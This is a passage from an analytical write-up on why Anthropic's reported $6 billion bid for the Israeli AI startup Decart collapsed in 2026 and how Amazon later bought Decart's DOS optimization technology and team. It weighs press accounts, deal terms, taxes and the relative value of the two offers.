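The performance of DOS would have been the hardest to check. A fair test would run Decart's software on Claude, but Decart's engineers would then learn how Claude is built before Anthropic had committed to buying their company. If Anthropic's engineers read Decart's code, the deal failed, and Anthropic later wrote something similar, Decart could accuse it of stealing trade secrets. Companies usually avoid these problems by giving access to a small separate team or outside experts, or by testing on a stand-in model. Each method makes the result less certain, so Anthropic could have finished its inspection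 and still been unsure how much DOS would save.

### How a break fee would have changed the decision

A break fee is money one side owes the other for abandoning a deal. The final purchase agreement normally sets the fee, but Anthropic and Decart never signed one.

If Anthropic and Decart had signed an agreement that let Anthropic leave for any reason by paying a fee of 5%, or $300 million, Anthropic would have left only if it thought Decart was worth less than $5.7 billion. If it had later valued Decart at $5 billion, completing the purchase would have meant losing $1 billion, so it would have paid the fee and left. At a valuation of $5.8 billion, it would have gone ahead, because the $200 million loss would have been smaller than the fee.

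With no fee for withdrawing, Anthropic had enough reason to leave or ask for a lower price if it valued Decart at anything below $6 billion. Its withdrawal therefore doesn't show that the inspection went badly. A small disappointment could have been enough, especially if Anthropic had been undecided from the start.

Real agreements are usually stricter than this example. They limit when the buyer can pay to withdraw, and in other cases the seller can ask a court to enforce the purchase. Decart had no claim comparable to Twitter's in 2022, when Elon Musk tried to abandon his signed agreement to buy the company for $44 billion. Twitter sued him, and he completed the purchase.

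### Where the explanations came from

| Explanation | Who offered it | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The technology impressed Anthropic less on inspection | Globes, crediting Bloomberg | Conjecture |
| Anthropic could build or buy the same for less | Globes, crediting Bloomberg | Conjecture |
| Decart's business was too small or unsettled | Globes, crediting Bloomberg | Conjecture |
| The founders refused to move to San Francisco | People close to Decart, in Globes | Unnamed sources on one side |
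| A large purchase was unwelcome just before the IPO | "Speculations in the market", in Globes; The Next Web's analysis | Conjecture |

Only the dispute over moving comes from people who may have known what happened in the talks. Globes presented the first three explanations as Bloomberg's speculation, but the other retellings of Bloomberg's story do not include them. Those outlets may have left out a passage of commentary, or Globes may have mixed its own analysis with Bloomberg's.

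The English headline in Globes is more definite than the article. It says that due diligence and the move to the US "derailed" the acquisition, and the line below it mentions problems in the due diligence. But the article describes no problem that Anthropic found, only what the company might have thought of the technology and the business. The Hebrew headline presents the article as revealing the reasons, but the summary lists only "possible reasons", the demand to move and the IPO, and mentions no problem in the due diligence. A day later, Gilad again wrote of possible reasons that people in the industry were suggesting. Readers who saw only the English headline could reasonably have thought that Anthropic had found something wrong with Decart, but Globes did not report that.

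### Disappointment with the technology

According to Globes, Anthropic may not have been impressed enough by Decart's technology, or its view of the technology may have changed during the inspection. This would fit the order of events, since Anthropic left after inspecting the company, and the weak public evidence that DOS could speed up a model like Claude. Anthropic's engineers could have confirmed all of Decart's claims and still found that DOS added little to their own software.

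But the order of events is weak evidence. Negotiators usually settle the price, the form of payment and the founders' jobs while the inspection is under way, so a dispute over any of these could also have ended the talks at about this point. Buyers who find a flaw often ask for a discount before they give up, and no account of the withdrawal mentions a lower offer. Such an offer could easily have stayed secret, though, because few details of the talks leaked.

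Globes' sources close to Decart were convinced that Anthropic was enthusiastic about the technology, but they had a strong interest in saying so. Decart's owners needed another buyer, and Gilad warned that they might have trouble finding one after rejecting Nvidia. Globes doubted that Nvidia could pay what they wanted, since it had just completed its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A rumor that DOS had failed Anthropic's inspection would have scared off other bidders or lowered their offers. Decart's side therefore had reason to deny the rumor whether or not it was true, so the denial is almost no evidence either way.

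A better objection is that Amazon decided to pay more than $7.5 billion, a figure Globes reported in November. This suggests that DOS has value, although it could be worth more to a chipmaker than to Anthropic.

### Cheaper ways to get the same savings

Anthropic may have liked the technology but decided it could develop something similar or buy a similar company for less. Globes did not name such a company. The case for building is stronger because, at a saving of 10%, the purchase would have lost money if Anthropic's own engineers could have caught up with Decart within a year.

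Anthropic knew what its own engineers could do before it offered $6 billion, so something would have had to change its mind during the talks. It could have learned from the inspection that Decart's advantage came from a few methods Anthropic's engineers already understood, rather than from years of accumulated code. Confidentiality rules would have stopped Anthropic from copying Decart's code, but not from continuing work it had already begun.

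Anthropic could also have wanted the software without the company. One of Bloomberg's sources thought the two might still cooperate, and The Next Web noted that a commercial agreement would be a cheaper version of the same idea and "would not need explaining in a prospectus". Anthropic would hardly consider becoming a customer if it had found DOS useless. So if the source was right, price or ownership is a more likely reason for the withdrawal than a failed test. But the source may only have been polite, as people often are when negotiations fail.

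### A small and unsettled business

Globes' third suggestion was that Decart's business, which had changed direction several times, was too small for Anthropic. Globes acknowledged, however, that companies usually make such acquisitions to get exceptional technology.

Decart's revenue could hardly have mattered to Anthropic in itself. At the time of the August 2025 funding round, Calcalist reported, in an article summarized by the Technion, that Decart was bringing in tens of millions of dollars by speeding up GPUs. If that was $50 million a year, Anthropic earned as much in less than ten hours during the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's managers must also have known roughly how small Decart was when they made their offer.

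The revenue could still have mattered as evidence about the technology. Customers who renew and expand their contracts show that the software saves them money. If the inspection had found that most of the income came from one customer, or from projects that Decart's engineers had to customize by hand, Anthropic would have had less reason to expect DOS to work on its systems without much extra work. Calcalist had already reported in August that Decart earned its money mostly from individual projects.

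Decart's world-model business could also have been a problem. The Next Web described chip efficiency and world models as two businesses that "sit unusually far apart". Anthropic reportedly wanted the efficiency software, but buying the whole company would have meant also paying for Lucy and Oasis, then running them, selling them or shutting them down. A buyer can avoid this by buying only part of a company, as Amazon later did, but it is not known whether Anthropic proposed this.

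### The demand to move to San Francisco

People close to Decart told Globes that Anthropic's main demand was to move the company's center of operations from Tel Aviv to San Francisco, and that the Leitersdorf brothers and Shalev refused. The article is inconsistent about how many people would have had to relocate, referring first to the founders and "top talents", then to a significant part of the staff, and later to a plan under which the roughly 100 employees in Israel would move through personal agreements. Anthropic may also have wanted to transfer Decart's intellectual property.

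Such a demand would have made sense for Anthropic, because engineers who tune Claude have to work closely with the people who design it and would need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. Globes added that AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have development centers around the world but manage most development from San Francisco.

The founders had equally good reasons to refuse. Dean Leitersdorf had ambitions for Israel, and moving to the US would have been slow and expensive. Employees without the right to work there would have needed visas, and many would have had to move their families. Israel also generally treats the transfer of valuable technology to a foreign parent company as a taxable sale. At the standard corporate tax rate of 23%, transferring technology worth $5 billion could have cost more than $1 billion in tax.

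"Personal agreements" would have let each employee decide whether to join Anthropic, so the outcome was uncertain for Anthropic too. If 30 of the 100 had declined and left the company, Anthropic would have paid about $86 million for each person who joined, instead of $60 million. The loss would have been worse if the 30 included the best engineers, who could most easily find other jobs.

The August reports gave the opposite impression, presenting Decart as Anthropic's future base in Israel. On 13 August, Calcalistech's *Can Decart Put Israel on the AI Map?* (2026) said that Anthropic's logo might soon hang on the Tel Aviv tower where Decart had its offices. Three days later, חזני and שולמן stated the plan for a development center more firmly. After the withdrawal, The Jerusalem Post still described a first Israeli development center as the expected result of the purchase.

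Ynet's 8 September article on the deal's collapse repeated its August claim that Anthropic would move a significant part of its activity to Israel. It also still described Decart's engineers as one of the attractions of "the emerging deal". Both passages look like old text that nobody had updated, so they are not new evidence against the story about San Francisco.

The two plans may have been compatible, if Anthropic intended to keep an office in Tel Aviv while moving the founders and the most important engineers to California. Or Anthropic may have changed its mind during the talks, perhaps because the inspection convinced it that the engineers were worth more than the code. It never announced an Israeli development center. Globes reported a week before the withdrawal that Anthropic planned to expand marketing and sales in Israel, but those plans required no engineers there.

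The timing of Anthropic's demand is also unknown. The founders turned down Nvidia in the hope of becoming Anthropic's Israeli base, so they probably either learned later that Anthropic wanted them in San Francisco, or already knew and thought they could talk Anthropic out of it.

By refusing to move, the founders would have risked their $3.84 billion share of the price. Founders do sometimes turn down such sums, but moving may also have been one of several disagreements, and Decart's side may have later emphasized it because it made the company look best.

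Globes is the only source for the dispute. Its article makes at least one clear mistake about Decart, describing most of its work as research on language models, when the company was best known for video models and for software that makes other models run faster. The sources may still have been right that Anthropic demanded the founders move, since people close to Decart would know about that. They would know less about whether Anthropic would have bought the company if the founders had agreed.

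### The approaching IPO

When the talks ended, Anthropic was hoping to go public within weeks, possibly in September. Globes reported speculation that it did not want to make such a large move just before the listing. The Next Web argued that buying Decart would have helped Anthropic present itself as efficient, but that a 50% premium over a four-month-old valuation would have been hard to defend to new shareholders.

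The deal would have diluted existing shareholders very little, because Decart's price was small compared with Anthropic's valuation. It could have had a more noticeable effect on reported profit. Under US accounting rules, payments that founders lose if they leave early count as salary costs, spread over the years they have to stay. If half of the founders' $3.84 billion had depended on their staying for four years, Anthropic would have reported an extra cost of $480 million a year.

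In August, חזני and שולמן cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic had told investors about its first positive EBITDA, a measure of operating profit before certain accounting costs. Anthropic had an operating loss in the third quarter, when it withdrew its bid. Its managers could not have known the exact result in early September, but they would have known how much they were spending on short-term computing. High computing bills made Decart's software more useful to Anthropic but also made other new costs harder to justify.

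The main weakness of the IPO explanation is that the listing was no surprise. Anthropic had confidentially filed its S-1 more than two months before the talks became public, and חזני and שולמן reported in August that the companies might sign a deal before the listing. If Anthropic's managers thought a large purchase would look bad in a prospectus, they could have foreseen the problem before starting talks.

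The IPO situation could still have changed during the talks. חזני and שולמן reported that Anthropic was late in publishing its prospectus and that the Decart purchase might have contributed to the delay. A company has to describe important acquisitions to new investors, which is difficult when a deal is almost final. Dropping Decart would have removed this problem, but Anthropic took another seven weeks to publish the S-1, so the talks were probably not the only cause of the delay.

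Globes also mentioned a possible fall in the value of Anthropic's shares and suggested that shareholders might have sold when the lock-up period began. That timing makes little sense, because shareholders cannot sell during a lock-up and the IPO had not taken place. Investors could have sold shares privately at lower prices, but Globes gave no figures.

A disagreement over the price at which Anthropic would value its shares is a more plausible explanation. The stock market would set that price after the listing, and Globes suggested that both companies may have decided to wait until then before reconsidering the purchase. If so, Decart's owners took a risk by remaining without a deal, and Anthropic risked losing the company to another buyer. Amazon then agreed to buy it.

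### Later reports and the IPO filing

The November coverage of Amazon's purchase added little about Anthropic's reasons. i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) repeated that Anthropic had walked away from advanced talks. This supports Bloomberg's account of which side ended the talks, but i24NEWS may have relied on the September reports.

The figures that reporters have taken from Anthropic's S-1 are only indirect evidence of why it left the talks. They show how much efficient software could have saved and how much Anthropic's costs rose in the quarter when it withdrew. The filing was unlikely to give the reason, because US rules do not generally require a company to explain why it abandoned an acquisition before signing an agreement.

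### Who ended the talks

At 6:46 on 8 September, Globes reported that Anthropic had withdrawn unilaterally and called this a blow to Decart's morale. By 13:26, Globes was citing sources close to Decart and reporting that it was "not at all certain" that Anthropic had left voluntarily. The quick change suggests that Decart's side wanted to correct the impression left by the morning's headlines. It may have done so out of self-interest, but the correction could still be accurate.

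The two accounts do not contradict each other if events happened in this order:

1. Anthropic made moving to San Francisco a condition of the purchase.
2. The founders refused.
3. Anthropic decided that Decart was not worth $6 billion if its team stayed in Tel Aviv, and ended the talks.

Someone at Anthropic could then truthfully say that the company had decided against the purchase, and someone at Decart could truthfully say that the founders had rejected Anthropic's terms. Both accounts could also be true if Anthropic had asked for a lower price after the inspection and Decart had refused.

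Both sides also had reasons to prefer their own version. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and turning down a $6 billion purchase after inspecting it would make the company look careful with money. Decart was still for sale, and its founders' refusal to leave Tel Aviv would put off the next buyer less than the news that its technology had disappointed Anthropic.

Bloomberg's account of who stopped negotiating is better supported, because even in the story about San Francisco, Anthropic leaves after not getting what it wanted. If the founders could have saved the deal by agreeing to move, their refusal decided the outcome as much as Anthropic's withdrawal did. But if Anthropic had already lost interest because of the price, the technology or the IPO, agreeing to move would have made no difference.

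## Amazon's purchase of Decart's technology

After Anthropic withdrew, Decart tried to revive its talks with Nvidia, but Nvidia refused, according to i24NEWS. No other company had seriously negotiated to buy Decart. Eleven weeks later, Amazon announced a deal at a reported price 25% above Anthropic's bid.

### From the October talks to a signed agreement

The Wall Street Journal reported in October that Amazon was in talks to buy Decart for about $7 billion. Its sources expected a deal soon but warned that the talks could fail or another bidder could appear, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon reportedly weighs $7B startup acquisition as AI spending accelerates* (2026).

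Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip division, led the purchase, according to Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026). He had publicly praised Decart's results on Trainium in May, before the talks began. The companies signed on the night of Sunday 22 November, and Amazon announced the agreement the next day, a week before the re:Invent conference where Globes had expected it to present the deal.

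Reports of the price vary slightly. Bloomberg reported $7.5 billion, Globes reported a higher figure, and The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL* (2026), a summary of Israeli financial reports, gave "up to $7.5 billion". "Up to" fits the reported terms best because part of the payment depends on Decart's team meeting targets.

In the United States, regulators normally have 30 days after the companies file their papers to decide whether to investigate further, so the lack of clearance by 30 November is no sign of trouble.

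### What Amazon gets and what stays behind

Dina reported, citing Bloomberg's source, that Amazon is buying DOS and taking on the technical team but not buying Decart's AI models. Amazon's announcement is consistent with this, since it mentions only the optimization technology.

Lucy and Oasis therefore stay with Decart, but it is unclear who will run them. The people who built the models are leaving, and Amazon will own the software that makes them fast. Decart would probably need new engineers and a license from Amazon to keep selling Lucy as a live service. Neither company is known to have announced a license, a new chief executive or a plan for the models. Decart could keep them running with a small staff, sell them or shut them down.

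DOS's customers face a similar uncertainty. Decart had licensed the software to other cloud providers, which compete with Amazon. According to Globes, Amazon will use the technology in Trainium and in Inferentia, its chips for running finished models. Amazon also rents out Nvidia chips, so it has a reason to keep DOS working on those, but much less reason to improve it for Google's TPUs.

### Buying technology instead of a company

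Anthropic had discussed buying the whole of Decart. Amazon's deal works differently in several ways.

| | Buying the company | Buying its technology and hiring its team |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the money | Shareholders, for their shares | The company, for its technology, and staff, for joining |
| Investors afterwards | Have sold their shares | Still own the company, which can pay the money out to them |
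| Debts and lawsuits | Pass to the buyer with the company | Mostly stay with the seller |
| Customer contracts | Usually continue | Have to be transferred, often with the customer's consent |
| Employees | Keep their existing employer | Have to accept new jobs |

Nvidia may profit from the deal even though it refused to buy Decart. It has owned shares since May, and if Decart pays out all the money in proportion to ownership, shareholders will receive $75 million before tax for each 1% they own. Nvidia would also keep its stake in what remains of Decart.

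The deal's structure gives Amazon some protection from legal claims over Decart's past conduct. If a game company sued over the footage used to train Oasis, for example, it would normally have to sue the remaining company. But a court can sometimes hold a buyer responsible too, especially if the buyer has in effect continued the seller's business.

Hiring people does not usually require merger approval, and neither does a license that leaves the seller free to license the same technology to others. In 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, a startup developing AI agents, and paid an undisclosed amount to use its technology. About 20 employees stayed at Adept under a new chief executive, according to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Top Execs from AGI Startup Adept* (2024). Sherwood News compared the arrangement to Microsoft's deal with Inflection, another AI startup, a deal that US regulators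 were investigating as a possible attempt to avoid merger review.

Amazon is not avoiding regulatory review this time. US notification rules cover large purchases of assets, including technology, as well as shares, and Amazon has made clearance a condition of the deal. Amazon more likely chose to buy assets because it can then leave out the video models, which it apparently did not want.

### Five years of payments

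i24NEWS, citing Calcalist, reported that Amazon will pay in cash and shares, in several instalments. Globes also reported cash and shares on 19 November, but four days later it reported only shares, in an article that calculated the founders' tax as if they would receive everything in cash. The reporting better supports a payment in cash and shares than one in shares alone.

The founders' 64% of Decart would entitle them to $4.8 billion of the $7.5 billion, or $1.6 billion each if they hold equal stakes. *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים* (גלעד, 2026) reports that about 100 employees would share roughly $450 million, an average of about $4.5 million each. The remaining $2.25 billion would go to investors. Those who bought shares in May would receive about $1.88 for each dollar invested, compared with $1.50 at Anthropic's price.

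The founders have to stay at Amazon for five years to collect the full amount, and most of their money comes in the later years. Globes called five years exceptionally long for an acquisition. The long commitment makes sense because Amazon is buying chip software, and it needs the people who can write the next version as much as it needs the current one.

These sums assume that the founders are selling their shares. If Amazon instead paid all $7.5 billion to Decart for its technology, Decart could owe corporate tax before distributing the money. At Israel's standard rate of 23%, the tax would be about $1.7 billion. The founders' share of the remainder would be $3.7 billion before personal taxes, slightly less than the $3.84 billion they could have expected from Anthropic. The actual tax may be much lower, because Israel offers reduced rates to many technology companies and Amazon may pay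 some of the money directly to staff. How Amazon will divide the payment is unknown.

### Amazon's reasons

Amazon wants Trainium to compete with Nvidia's chips, but software is Trainium's main weakness. Most AI developers have years of code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving that code to another chip takes time and money. 陆 (2026), in *亚马逊收购Decart DOS优化栈，自研芯片软件生态补位战提速*, quoted the investor Guo Tao, who thought Amazon had bought DOS and its team to address this weakness by making chips more productive and code easier to move between them.

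In October, Amazon had already released TorchNeuron, a free tool that lets developers run existing PyTorch code on Trainium after changing one setting. But that code can still run slowly on the new chip. DOS could help speed it up, and its speed determines whether switching to Trainium saves the customer money.

Good software will matter even more if Amazon sells Trainium to other companies for their own data centers. Amazon's engineers can directly help a few very large cloud customers, but a company that buys chips for its own data center needs software that works well without their help. In April, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called such sales "quite possible", according to GeekWire's *Meta signs multibillion-dollar deal to use Amazon’s Graviton chips for agentic AI* (2026). By the end of November, Peddie described them as a plan.

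The possible gain is large. Amazon's chip business was earning more than $20 billion a year by April, though this includes Graviton, its general-purpose processor. If half of the $20 billion came from Trainium, and DOS let Amazon earn 10% more from the same chips, the extra $1 billion a year would cover the price in seven and a half years. If Trainium revenue also doubled every year, it would take just over three years. Such growth is plausible, since Amazon reported that customers' spending commitments for Trainium were more than 20 times as high in the third quarter as a year earlier.

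Amazon also knew more about Decart than most buyers know about a target. The two companies had worked together on Trainium since 2025, so Amazon's engineers had had more than a year to see what Decart could do on Amazon's hardware. In the announcement, Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and custom chips, called Decart's staff a "technologically fearless team", though praise in a press release is weak evidence of the team's ability.

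### Comparing the two prices

| | Anthropic, August | Amazon, November |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price | About $6 billion | About $7.5 billion |
| Purchase | The whole company | DOS, the founders and the technical team |
| Payment | Mostly or entirely in Anthropic shares, not yet publicly traded | Cash and publicly traded Amazon shares |
| Timing | Unknown | Instalments, with targets over five years |
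| Outcome | No final agreement | Signed, awaiting clearance |

The 25% difference could overstate how much more Amazon is paying, because money that arrives later is worth less today. Suppose Amazon paid $1.5 billion at the end of each of the next five years. The value of those payments today would be:

value today = 1.5/(1 + *r*) + 1.5/(1 + *r*)² + … + 1.5/(1 + *r*)⁵

Here *r* is the yearly return that the owners could earn on the money if they had it now.

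| Yearly return | Value today |
|---|---|
| 0% | $7.5 billion |
| 5% | $6.5 billion |
| 8% | $6.0 billion |
| 10% | $5.7 billion |

The premium would disappear at 8%, or if Decart's team missed targets worth a fifth of the price. But if Amazon has promised a fixed number of shares instead of fixed dollar amounts, the delay costs the owners much less, because the shares can rise in value while they wait.

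Other differences make Amazon's price look higher than the headline figure suggests. Amazon is paying for only part of Decart, and the owners keep the rest, including the video models and probably the company's cash. If Decart still had $350 million in cash, a $6 billion bid for the whole company would have valued everything else at $5.65 billion, and Amazon's price would be 33% higher than that. The two bids could therefore have been close in value, or Amazon's could have been worth considerably more.

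Amazon's price is strong evidence against the idea that Anthropic found the technology worthless, because Amazon had used Decart's work on its own chips and was unlikely to offer billions for software that did nothing. However, the price may overstate what DOS is worth, since Decart's owners could use the earlier offers from Anthropic and Nvidia to ask for more.

The price also does not show that Anthropic was wrong to leave, because software worth $7.5 billion to Amazon could easily have been worth less than $6 billion to Anthropic. Suppose DOS raises an Amazon customer's use of Trainium from 40% of peak speed to 60%. The customer's chips then do 50% more work. If Anthropic's engineers had already reached 60%, and DOS could raise this only to 63%, Anthropic would gain 5%. Amazon can also sell the same improvement to every Trainium customer and use what Decart's engineers know to design Trainium4,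 which is already in development. Anthropic would have used DOS only for its own work, about half of which would run on Google's chips in the long run.

### Where the team will work

It is not publicly known where Decart's staff will work once they join Amazon. People close to Decart blamed the failure of the Anthropic talks on a demand to move to San Francisco.

Decart's team seems likely to stay in Tel Aviv. The company is based there, Annapurna began as an Israeli startup, and Bshara is Israeli. None of the reports on the deal mentions a move abroad. If the team stays, that would only modestly support the story that the Anthropic talks failed over relocation, because the team might also have stayed if the talks had failed over price. If the founders moved to the United States for Amazon, the story would be much harder to believe.

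The founders made a five-year commitment, so they were evidently willing to give up their independence and work for a large American company. A general reluctance to do so is therefore unlikely to have stopped the Anthropic deal.

On 19 November, Globes mentioned the Anthropic talks again but not the relocation dispute, for which it is the only source. It wrote that buying Decart could have given Anthropic its first research and development site in Israel. The November article neither contradicts nor strengthens the September account.

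### Anthropic as Amazon's customer

Anthropic may still benefit from DOS, because it is one of the largest users of Trainium. Amazon and Anthropic expanded their partnership in April 2026. Amazon invested another $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the technology news site devtake. Anthropic later put the minimum at $110.0 billion in its S-1, an average of about $11 billion a year.

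If Decart's engineers made Trainium 10% more productive for Claude and Amazon charged nothing extra, Anthropic would get additional computing worth about $1.1 billion a year without buying Decart. A 2% improvement would be worth about $220 million a year. Amazon has reason to share these gains because it owns part of Anthropic and wants Trainium to attract customers. According to Xinhua's *Amazon buys Israeli startup Decart AI's tech for estimated 7.5 bln USD* (2026), Amazon expects the purchase to help its cloud customers train models faster and run them at lower cost.

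Anthropic would probably gain less than a typical customer, because improvements to Amazon's standard software may duplicate some of the work of Anthropic's own engineers. Tuning the software more closely to Claude would mean showing Amazon how Claude is built, and DeSantis is responsible for Amazon's own AI models as well as its chips.

Amazon also has no reason to reserve the improvements for Anthropic. OpenAI agreed earlier in 2026 to use Trainium as part of a $100 billion cloud deal, and Meta and Uber are reportedly among the other customers for Amazon's chips. Anthropic could have kept DOS from its rivals if it had bought Decart. It may still get some of the same savings as an Amazon customer, for far less money, but OpenAI can get them too.
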